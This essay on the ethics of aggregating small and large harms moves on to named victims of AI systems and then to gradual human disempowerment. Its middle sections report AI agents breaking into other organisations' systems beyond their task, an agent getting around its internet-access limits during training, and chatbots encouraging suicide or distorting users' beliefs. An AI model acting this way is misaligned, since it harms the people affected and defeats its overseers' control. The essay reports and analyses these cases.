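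Other differences concern consent, benefit and responsibility. Drivers choose to drive and gain from higher speeds, but children have little choice, and some of the people killed by exhaust fumes may never go near a car. A government that keeps the higher limit arguably lets people die rather than killing them. Norcross tests whether that matters by imagining a man who is carrying the only cure for a town's headaches and, hurrying to catch a train, passes a drowning baby without stopping. Leaving the baby seems about as wrong as killing someone to cure the headaches.

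A better reply is that slower driving may be a far greater loss to each person than a headache. Ten minutes a day over 40 years comes to about 100 days, and a person might well be allowed to keep 100 days of her life rather than save a stranger. Tomlin mentions a similar argument in health care, where a lifetime of untreated minor ailments may be relevant when weighed against a death even if no single ailment is. But this reply doesn't cover a higher speed limit for one holiday weekend, which would save each driver a few minutes and might still lead to a death. I suspect most people would accept that higher limit too.

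### Small steps from a death to a headache

Norcross also uses a spectrum argument, a series of small steps, to conclude that some number of mild headaches is worse than one death. The first step is that severe mutilation of enough people is worse than one death. The next is that some slightly lesser injury, if enough people suffer it, is worse than those mutilations. The series continues through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches. The conclusion follows if every step is right and "worse than" is transitive (if X is worse than Y and Y is worse than Z, then X is worse than Z).

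One way to resist this argument is to reject one of its steps and hold that some harm on the scale is so bad that no number of slightly lesser harms could outweigh it. Norcross points out that if death is that harm, one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. He finds it even less plausible that the harm is something less bad than death.

The other response is to reject transitivity. Norcross illustrates the problem with this using a runaway trolley whose driver can cause one death, a million broken legs or ten billion headaches. Suppose the broken legs are worse than the death, the headaches are worse than the broken legs, and the death is worse than the headaches. Then whatever the driver chooses, another option would have been better.

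Voorhoeve and Kamm can avoid this result because their views concern whom we ought to save rather than which outcome is worse, and whom we ought to save may depend on who else needs help. Suppose that ten severe impairments outweigh one death, that ten mild impairments outweigh one severe one, and that mild impairments don't count against a death. If we can save either 100 people from mild impairment or ten from severe impairment, we should save the 100. If saving a dying person becomes a third option, we should save the ten. The dying person's presence changes whom we should save even though we don't save him, which looks irrational. Voorhoeve and Kamm answer that it would be disrespectful to let him die to prevent mild impairments, but not to prevent severe ones. Tomlin finds this answer convincing.

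### The lifeboat that turns around

Tomlin's own objection arises when the dying person joins one of the existing groups. A lifeboat crew is heading for the 100 people with mild impairments when it learns that a dying person is with them. If the fourth step compares every claim with the strongest one in the whole situation, the mild impairments stop counting. The ten severe impairments then outweigh the one death, so the crew must turn around, even though it would have saved the dying person and the 100 others by carrying on.

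If the fourth step instead compares each claim only with those on the other side, the lifeboat can carry on, but a different case goes wrong. Suppose one dying person is weighed against ten people facing severe impairment, and the ten narrowly win. Then one person facing mild impairment joins the dying person, and a billion such people join the ten. The single mild impairment counts because it is compared with severe impairments, while the billion don't count because they are compared with a death. That one added claim can tip the decision towards the smaller group.

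Tomlin tried two more complicated rules, and each broke at least one of two principles in some case. The principles are that equal claims should have equal weight and that adding a claim to a group should never make the group less worth saving. He had been prepared to accept this form of limited aggregation until he worked through these cases.

He also doubts that Voorhoeve's test applies to most health budgets. Suppose a hospital has $1 million, two patients need operations costing $500,000 each, and a billion people need headache pills costing a tenth of a cent each. No two of these claims compete in Voorhoeve's sense, because the hospital could afford to treat any two of the patients. The test would apply if the hospital compared every claim with the strongest one overall, but the results would be odd. Even if the hospital could save its one dying patient cheaply, it would have to ignore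 mild impairments out of respect for someone it was already saving. It would then spend the rest of its money on a few severe and expensive cases, even where treating the mild ones would do more good.

### Merging four hospital wards

In 2018, Joe Horton argued that every form of limited aggregation faces a "fatal dilemma". James Hart (2025), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, restates the dilemma with hospital wards. Suppose that four lost limbs balance one death, four lost fingers balance one case of paraplegia, and lost fingers are irrelevant to death. The hospital can then face four separate choices.

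| Choice | Whom limited aggregation favours |
|---|---|
| One death or five lost limbs | Limb patients |
| 100 cases of paraplegia or 1,000 lost fingers | Finger patients |
| One death or 1,000 lost fingers | Dying patient |
| 100 cases of paraplegia or five lost limbs | Paraplegia patients |

Now suppose the wards are merged, so that the hospital must save either the dying patient and the paraplegia patients, or the limb and finger patients. In the first two rows, the limb and finger patients win, and in the last two, the others do. Whichever pair of groups the hospital saves, each group in it lost one of the separate contests. Every limited view must therefore reject the principle that two groups that win separately should still win when combined.

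Horton illustrates the point with two pairs of buttons, one pair for each of the first two choices. Someone whose arms are too short to reach both pairs at once should save the limb patients and then the finger patients. If his arms were slightly longer, he could press two buttons together and would be permitted to save the other two groups instead.

Hart accepts that the conflict is unavoidable but denies that it is a decisive objection. He argues that if neither choice restricts the other, we should make them separately, even if our arms are long enough to press both buttons at once. If saving one group rules out saving another, we face a single decision. He compares this with football, where the side with the better player in every position can lose to a side whose players work well together.

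Hart takes a different result more seriously. Suppose a hospital is about to save one dying patient in the first ward rather than 1,000 fingers in the second. Then 100 people facing paraplegia join the first ward, and five people about to lose limbs join the second. Some versions of limited aggregation now favour the second ward, because the five limbs outweigh the death and the fingers outweigh the paraplegia. They do so even though the first ward gained more patients than the second, and its new patients have more serious conditions.

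His solution, "Match by Closeness", sets the most similar claims against each other first. The limb claims are closer to paraplegia than to death, so the paraplegia patients cancel them out. The fingers are irrelevant because nothing is then left to outweigh the death, so the hospital saves the first ward. But administrators can still change who lives by merging wards. When the wards are separate, the hospital saves five limbs instead of the dying patient, but after the merger it saves him.

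Other repairs match claims in stages. Victor Tadros asks whether enough relevant claims match the strongest one, then moves to the next strongest. Van Gils's "sequential claims-matching" is a related method. Tomlin worries that once other claims have matched all the deaths, a single mild headache could determine whether we save hundreds of thousands of lives. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, tries to base limited aggregation on what we can justify to each individual, and extends it to more complex cases. A better justification might make the conflict between the wards easier to accept, but anyone who agrees with all four rows of the table would still face that conflict.

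Tim Henning argues that people in danger are entitled to a say in whom rescuers save, so rescuers should do what those people would decide if each had an equal vote. If everyone votes for her own rescue, the larger group wins without rescuers having to add claims together. This works well when everyone faces the same harm. In the transmitter room, however, a simple majority of self-interested voters would leave the worker in agony until the match ends.

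### Small risks and repeated decisions

Voorhoeve limited his test to cases in which the outcomes are certain. Extending it to risk requires deciding how strong a claim is when the loss may never happen. If a one-in-a-million chance of death gives someone only a tiny claim, no number of such claims can count against one certain death. Ex ante contractualism implies the same.

*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) gives another argument against defenders who count the expected deaths instead. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death, since the risk would kill five of them on average. But it also seems better for people to run that risk than to have a day-long headache, and anyone who drives to a pharmacy for painkillers accepts some risk of this kind. Together, these judgements imply that enough headaches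 are worse than a death. The second judgement is most convincing when the same person has the headache and runs the risk, and much less so when one person's relief endangers somebody else.

Horton later argued that limited aggregation also goes wrong when people make many risky decisions one after another. Suppose a doctor can either cure one patient's headache or remove a 1 in 100 million risk of death from another patient. Curing the headache seems reasonable. But if doctors make that choice a billion times, they will cure a billion headaches and let about ten people die. Limited aggregation would forbid that trade if it were a single choice.

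In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu (2021) replies that the problem doesn't depend on risk, because a series of choices whose outcomes are certain can also produce it. Wu argues that the real conflict is with some principles about how choices made at different times should fit together. Wu rejects those principles, partly because they also conflict with the common view that people may sometimes favour their own interests. This defence suits separate individuals better than a health service, which can foresee the combined result of its decisions. The service could judge its whole policy at once, but it would then need a way to decide which choices belong to the same policy.

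### Harms too small to notice

Derek Parfit's case of the harmless torturers, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), raises a different problem. Each of 1,000 torturers used to turn a switch 1,000 times on his own victim, who ended up in severe pain. Now each presses a button that turns the switch once for every one of the 1,000 victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

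The $20 billing charge leaves each of a million customers with a small loss, whereas each torture victim suffers a large loss made up of 1,000 tiny contributions. If we judge all the button presses together, they are wrong on every position, because each victim has a serious complaint of her own and we don't need to add losses across people.

The positions give different verdicts if we judge one press at a time. Suppose each press adds a thousandth of a severe pain to each of 1,000 victims. The total is one severe pain, the same as each torturer used to inflict, so the press is wrong under full aggregation. On the other two views, no victim has more than a negligible complaint against any one torturer, so a torturer might be allowed to press the button for a small bonus. To avoid this result, defenders of those views need to judge the presses as a group. Parfit proposed something similar,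 that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

A change nobody can feel may still do harm, though Warren Quinn's example of the self-torturer can suggest otherwise. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 and receives $10,000 each time he moves up one. He never feels a difference between neighbouring settings, but at the top he is in such pain that he would return all the money to go back to 0. Norcross replies that some of the steps must make a real difference. The man is screaming at 1,000 but not at 0, which would be impossible if his condition were exactly the same after every step. This doesn't prove that every step hurts him, but a torturer who raises the setting by one without knowing which steps matter should still expect to do an average share of the damage.

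The self-torturer can compare his own pain with his own money, but when small losses and large gains fall on different people, the three positions can disagree sharply. Suppose the $20 charge raises $20 million to save one person's life. Anti-aggregation favours the charge, and so does limited aggregation if it is wrong to keep $20 rather than save a stranger. Full aggregation might not, because at the EPA's figure of about $11.7 million per life, the customers would lose more than the rescue was worth.

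Suppose instead that the money goes to 1,000 people who each receive $20,000 and are no worse off than the customers. Each recipient gains far more than any customer loses, so anti-aggregation again seems to favour the charge, and limited aggregation may too. Full aggregation gives no reason to move the money, and counts against moving it if an extra dollar means less to someone receiving thousands. The rule that protects one worker from being outweighed by millions of football fans therefore gives a million customers little protection from a charge that greatly benefits a few people.

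Defenders can answer that the customers have a right to their money, and that Voorhoeve's test covers only public help with naturally occurring harms. But then the customers' protection comes from their rights, not from a comparison of losses. If one company imposed 50 such charges on the same customer, they might add up to a loss serious enough to count, but if 50 companies impose one charge each, no single decision takes more than $20 from anyone.

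## Named victims of AI systems and the responses they produced

Customers who each lose $20 have little reason to go to court, even if there are a million of them, but a parent whose child has died may have a strong one. Parents whose teenage children died after long conversations with chatbots brought the best-known claims against AI companies. Other harms involving AI also have publicly named victims. Police have arrested innocent people after false face-recognition matches, and in 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, entered the systems of several organisations.

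### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Character.AI runs an app on which people talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, became attached to one based on a figure from *Game of Thrones* and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports her claims that the company lacked safeguards against such a relationship and responded inadequately when Sewell wrote about harming himself. Garcia also sued Google, which had rehired the app's founders. Google responded that Character.AI was a separate company whose models it had never designed or managed, according to *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

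Character.AI argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbots' output. The judge rejected this and let most of the claims proceed, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

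Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational "headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The lawsuits probably contributed, but CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that the company was also losing $8–9 million a month. In December it announced a deal worth about $32 million to sell the app. If a judge approves the sale and it goes through, the chatbots will continue under a new owner.

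### Adam Raine and OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. They also claim that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death, responding much as tobacco companies did to smokers' lawsuits. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) summarises the court filing, in which the company argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

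The Raines have a kind of evidence that smokers lacked, because Adam's conversations with the chatbot survive and both sides can quote them. The logs can't establish what he would have done without it.

Their case has moved slowly. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped it with 11 others over Matthew Raine's opposition. The order put all 12 cases on hold until the court system assigned a trial judge. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the new judge was still approving the plaintiffs' legal team in August. Coordination spares the courts from deciding the same questions a dozen times, but the family who sued first must wait for the others.

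In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. A fourth plaintiff, James Gates, alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case for lack of evidence, so it has not been established that he was a victim.

### Laws on companion chatbots

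New York legislated first, in May 2025. It required companies offering companion chatbots to have a way to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. The Raines sued three months later, so their case could not have prompted the law.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025. The law imposes similar duties, adds protections for minors and lets injured users sue. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) credits the lawsuits with prompting the state's chatbot bills. The dates fit Garcia's lawsuit better than the Raines'. A state senator introduced SB 243 about three months after Garcia sued, and she campaigned for it. The bill was close to its final votes when the Raines sued, though Adam's death may have made it harder to oppose. The same day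 he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that campaigners wanted, which would have kept many companion chatbots away from children altogether.

Federal officials reacted to the Raine case within weeks. The Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots, and Garcia and Matthew Raine testified at a Senate hearing five days later. OpenAI introduced parental controls that September. In October, a year after Garcia sued, Character.AI said it would stop all under-18s, including those who had come to no harm, from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

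An internal company document prompted an even faster response. On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's guidelines had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the next day, and 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies before the end of the month. Reuters also named a 76-year-old man who had died on his way to meet a Meta chatbot, but Hawley's complaint was about the rules for children. A shocking sentence in the company's own guidelines apparently prompted action as effectively as an identifiable victim would have.

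State governments have also sued without waiting for an injured person. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 because one of its chatbots had allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The complaints mention harm to users' critical thinking and the collection of children's data, both spread across many people. But most of their examples are of physical harm or of things that could lead to it, such as encouraging suicide or giving dangerous medical advice. State officials seem to find victims useful for presenting a case, even though they don't need one to sue.

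### Arrests after false face-recognition matches

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters. Facial recognition software had wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to an image of a shoplifter, and the police held him for about 30 hours. When the *New York Times* reported his case that June, it became the first publicly known case of its kind in the United States. He sued in 2021. The police had already conceded that the investigation was poor, and the city settled in June 2024 for $300,000. It also agreed to stop arrests based on a match alone and to review earlier cases.

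The first restrictions on the technology came before Williams' case became public. San Francisco barred its police and other city agencies from using face recognition in May 2019, when opponents based their case on civil liberties and statistics. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but for no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft ended or suspended sales of face recognition to American police about two weeks before Williams' story appeared. A named victim, George Floyd, did influence their decisions, but his murder by a police officer did not involve face recognition.

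Detroit police repeated the mistake even after Williams' case became famous. In February 2023, they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. She sued that August, and within days the police chief announced tighter rules on using facial recognition matches to put together photo line-ups.

These two cases probably influenced what the rules said more than the decision to have them. Statistics could show that the software made more mistakes with some faces, but Williams' case showed how a mistake can lead to an arrest. After the match, the police put his picture in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had never seen the thief in person. A rule requiring independent evidence addresses that step and would help even if the software became more accurate.

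### AI agents inside other organisations' systems

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that it had been attacked a few days earlier. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that a group of its own agents had probably carried out the attack. The victims of Horizon took years to establish what had harmed them. Hugging Face had the skill to notice an intrusion and no reason to blame itself, and OpenAI had records of what its agents had done.

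On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. Agents also entered a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Naming the portal identifies the victim institution, but does not show whether any patient was harmed.

The table compares how quickly some of the responses to chatbots, face recognition and agents followed.

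| Event and date it became public | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia's suit, October 2024 | California senator introduces SB 243 | About 3 months |
| Raines' suit, 26 August 2025 | FTC questions seven companies | 16 days |
| Raines' suit, 26 August 2025 | Senate hearing | 21 days |
| Williams' arrest, June 2020 | Detroit agrees to limit arrests based on matches | 4 years |
| Hugging Face attack, 16 July 2026 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | 33 days |
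| Hugging Face attack, 16 July 2026 | Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | About 8 weeks |
| Hugging Face attack, 16 July 2026 | Eight states cite the incident in their suits | 90 days |

Other responses are harder to link to one event. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed this pause to an incident on 20 September in which an agent got around limits on its internet access during training. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. When New York's city council heard evidence on AI risks from company representatives and former employees on 5 October, there had already been several incidents to discuss.

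An official confirmed the FTC's wider investigation of AI companies on 30 September, but Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The investigation therefore does not appear to have been a response to that disclosure.

Sympathy for Hugging Face is unlikely to explain much of this, because it is a company and few people outside the industry would have grieved for it. Officials and rival developers had better reason to worry that agents had gone far beyond their task and that OpenAI had not stopped them in time. Iowa's suit against OpenAI, for example, adds a separate count about how the company tests autonomous agents. The victim mattered mainly as proof that the danger was real, whereas in Rokia's case sympathy for the victim was supposed to raise donations.

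### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter and other responses without a named victim

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026, was about how fast companies are developing the most capable AI systems. It addressed a general danger rather than an injury to any one person. However, it is an imperfect example of a response without a named victim, because it came within weeks of the Hugging Face attack and nobody can cleanly separate the effect of its argument from the effect of the incident. Drafts dated before the attack would show that the attack did not prompt the text, but not how many people signed, or how many officials paid attention, because of the news.

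An earlier letter avoids that problem. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory announced such a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026, after their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems. This suggests that companies respond more to incidents than to appeals. The comparison is rough, though, because AI systems had become far more capable by 2026, and the companies chose which kinds of work to pause.

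Governments acted in 2023 without a named victim. Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November and set up an institute to test advanced models. In the United States, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report some safety tests. Most of these measures involved information and testing, which cost companies much less than stopping development would.

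In a more recent case, Character.AI planned to sell its users' chat histories along with its app after going bankrupt. International Business Times UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reports that 42 attorneys general opposed the sale, which covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. None of these users was famous, and most probably did not know that their conversations were for sale. The company later said the buyer would not acquire the accounts or data of anyone under 18.

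The states' objection may have led to that exclusion, which protected people the public could not name. However, Character.AI was already notorious because of the death of a child, Sewell Setzer. A company with the same plan but no such history might have drawn fewer objections.

### Which AI harms leave a record

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports, is one of the main sources for counts of AI harms. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. Some of the increase may come from journalists paying more attention to AI. A typical entry describes an event that happened to somebody. If a million students each become slightly worse at writing because a chatbot does it for them, there may be no event to record. The database can show that reports of deepfakes or wrongful arrests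 are increasing, but not that these harms are larger than the ones it cannot record.

Surveys avoid this problem by asking people directly, and they suggest that the public does notice harms spread thinly across many people. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 Americans, 53% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, and 16% expected it to make them better. For forming meaningful relationships, the figures were 50% and 5%. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that participants worried more about present harms such as bias and misinformation than about human extinction. The public usually hears about bias and misinformation as general problems, so people can evidently be concerned about a harm without knowing a victim's name. But neither study compared responses to a named victim with responses to a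 diffuse harm of the same size, and telling a pollster that you are worried takes less effort than testifying to a legislature.

Lawsuits are more selective than surveys or databases. For a death to become a case, somebody has to find the conversations, blame the company and persuade a lawyer that a court might agree. Adam Raine's parents discovered his conversations on his phone after he died. A family that never unlocks the phone may never learn that a chatbot was involved. Lawyers also have reason to prefer the clearest cases, as they do with heat deaths. The harms that produce plaintiffs are the ones that enter court records, newspapers and incident databases, so a history written from those sources will make named victims look more necessary to a response than they are. Such a history omits problems that companies quietly fixed and harms that officials ignored because nobody came forward.

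The plaintiffs' lawyers in the OpenAI cases cite the company's figure of 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If those users die by suicide at the worldwide rate of roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year, about 63,000 of them die this way each year even if chatbots make no difference. If chatbots raised that number by 1%, 630 more people would die, but a bereaved family could infer from the statistics alone only about a 1% chance that the chatbot was responsible. If chatbots lowered it by 1%, 630 people would still be alive. Some of them might credit a chatbot that told them to seek help, but they would have no reason to sue, and nobody could confirm that they would otherwise have died.

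## Whether a gradual loss of human influence to AI has victims

The families suing chatbot companies can each point to a death. Some researchers think AI could do far greater damage without any such event. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as AI takes over the work people were needed for. Everyone might lose something this way, yet perhaps nobody could go to a court or a newspaper as a victim.

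### Why institutions might need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why institutions broadly serve people's interests. People control them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also cannot run without people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people pay attention to them and pass them on. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence on people matters more than deliberate control, but it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

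In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Most consumers earn their money by working. If AI did that work more cheaply, their income would fall unless governments replaced it, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. A government that taxes wages also has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them content. One that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to do either, and automated police would not refuse its orders. Cultural practices that ruined a community have tended to die out with it, but that limit would weaken if AI systems could create and spread ideas by themselves.

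People could lose influence even if no AI system seeks power. A company that insists that humans make its decisions may lose business to a faster rival, and a country that does so may fall behind its neighbours. People also cannot count on one institution to correct another, because companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to lobby the government.

Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states" as evidence for their argument about the state. These states rely on income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than theirs, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, and many governments spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work. But pensioners have votes and working relatives, and there has never been a country where most adults were no longer needed.

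Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different route to disaster. Smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs, accumulate and weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Many of the smaller harms have victims, and a collapse would have victims everywhere, but no one could easily name a victim of the loss of resilience in between. If a cyberattack brought the system down, people would probably blame the cyberattack. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, also notes that when several parties interact, it may be impossible to trace the harm to any one of them.

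### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026) criticised both accounts in *Why do we need social singularity?* for treating people as onlookers. The accounts include feedback that makes the danger worse, such as companies using profits to weaken regulation, but not feedback that would slow it, such as organised protest. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Many workers threatened by AI are highly skilled, so they may organise more effectively. Jedlička also expects AI to spread differently in Europe, China and the United States, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of human influence less likely.

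Resistance depends partly on whether people think of themselves as victims. They may think so, and protest, without good evidence of what harmed them, even though a court would require it. Jedlička observes that when a company cuts jobs, whether AI was the cause matters less than whether the public believes it was.

The critique is partly fair, but Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They argue that competitors will displace institutions that resist, and that automated surveillance could stop protests before they grow. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. History gives good reason to expect conflict over AI, but much less reason to expect the people who lose influence to win.

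### Ten million citizens and half of all decisions

Suppose ten million citizens have equal influence over all the decisions that shape their society, so each has one ten-millionth of the total. Automated systems then take over half of the decisions, and the citizens share the other half equally. Each citizen loses

1/10,000,000 − 1/20,000,000 = 1/20,000,000

of the total, and together they lose 10,000,000 × 1/20,000,000, or half.

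No citizen could notice a change this small in her own life. Comparing herself with her neighbours wouldn't reveal it either, because they have lost exactly as much, and she still has an equal say in whatever people still decide. Under limited aggregation, her loss is probably too small to count against anyone's serious claim, no matter how many others share it.

One reply is that she has lost half of her own influence, which sounds more serious than one twenty-millionth of everyone's, but her influence was already very small. A stronger reply is that dividing influence by the number of citizens leaves out what they can do together. Under majority rule, any 5,000,001 citizens who agreed could once settle any question, and now they can settle only half of them. A majority has lost that power, although no individual ever had it.

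The harm from losing influence to AI might fall heavily on particular people. If citizens no longer control decisions about hospitals, and automated systems close some of them, patients could die. Their families would have a serious complaint about the closures, but they would find it harder to show that people would have kept the hospitals open, and harder still to trace the deaths to a loss of influence years earlier.

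People also differ greatly in how much influence they actually have. A trade union or a senior civil servant would notice the loss long before an ordinary voter, and someone whom officials already ignored might have almost nothing to lose.

### Nineteen missing jobs and 119 rejected applicants

In the second example, which also uses invented figures, a firm used to hire 100 of every 200 applicants. After adopting AI it hires 81. Nineteen people have missed out on a job because of the change, but the firm has rejected 119, and 100 of them would have failed anyway. If nothing else is known about the applicants, the chance that a particular rejected applicant is one of the 19 is

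19 ÷ 119 = 16%.

That is far below the "more likely than not" standard of many civil courts. Even if the firm stopped hiring altogether, the figure would only reach 100 ÷ 200, or exactly 50%, so no applicant could meet the standard from these numbers alone. If 1,000 people had applied for the original 100 jobs and the firm made 19 fewer hires, the chance for each rejected applicant would be only 2%.

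The firm may know more than the applicants do. If it ranked all 200 and still wants the same qualities, it could identify the 19 as those in places 82 to 100. But AI may have changed which qualities the firm wants, in which case the old ranking would not identify them. The firm also has no reason to tell the person in 82nd place what she missed.

Before the firm decides, each applicant's chance of a job falls from 50% to 40.5%. The ex ante view judges people's complaints by their prospects, so on this view all 200 have lost something, including the 81 who go on to get jobs and are unlikely to complain.

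### Young workers in exposed occupations

Real employment figures show a similar pattern, in which employers hire fewer people and few workers can say that AI took their job. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations more exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses.

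*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the results, reports that the gap was 15% a year earlier and comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing jobs. Employment of young workers fell by about 11% from November 2022 in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. The ratio is 0.89 ÷ 1.10, or 0.81, which gives the 19% shortfall. Roughly half of that shortfall is growth that occurred only in the less exposed occupations, so it consists of jobs that nobody ever held or could have lost.

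The 19% is a shortfall in people employed, not in applicants hired, so it doesn't mean a typical firm now makes 81 job offers instead of 100. AI also may not have caused all of the shortfall, or any of it. Critics objected as soon as the first version of the study appeared in August 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Rising interest rates, remote work and a slump in the technology industry are other possible causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or control for exposure to interest rates and remote work. The gap has also kept growing long after interest rates peaked. Employment has fallen mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and is flat or rising where they use it to assist workers.

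But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of the differences began before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys, and estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring depend heavily on the method of calculation. The researchers describe the figures as patterns and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. Those findings support the pattern, but 2022 is early for an effect of ChatGPT, which was released at the end of November that year.

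A young graduate who can't find work can't be sure whether AI is the reason. Economists disagree about how many jobs AI has removed, and even with an exact total, she couldn't tell whether one of those jobs would have been hers.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million chatbot conversations

A company that runs a chatbot has records of what each user said to the chatbot, so harm to users might be easier to find than harm to job applicants. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

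Because one can seldom tell from a transcript what someone values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. A chatbot that confirms a user's belief in a government plot against him creates a severe potential for distorted beliefs. A user who keeps asking a chatbot whether other people are good or bad risks handing over her moral judgement, and one who lets it write every message to her partner risks acting in ways that are not her own.

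A smaller Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest. The most common severe problem was the potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Each of the other two kinds was severe in one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

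The researchers also found signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations, and their actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent a message the chatbot drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret and went on believing them.

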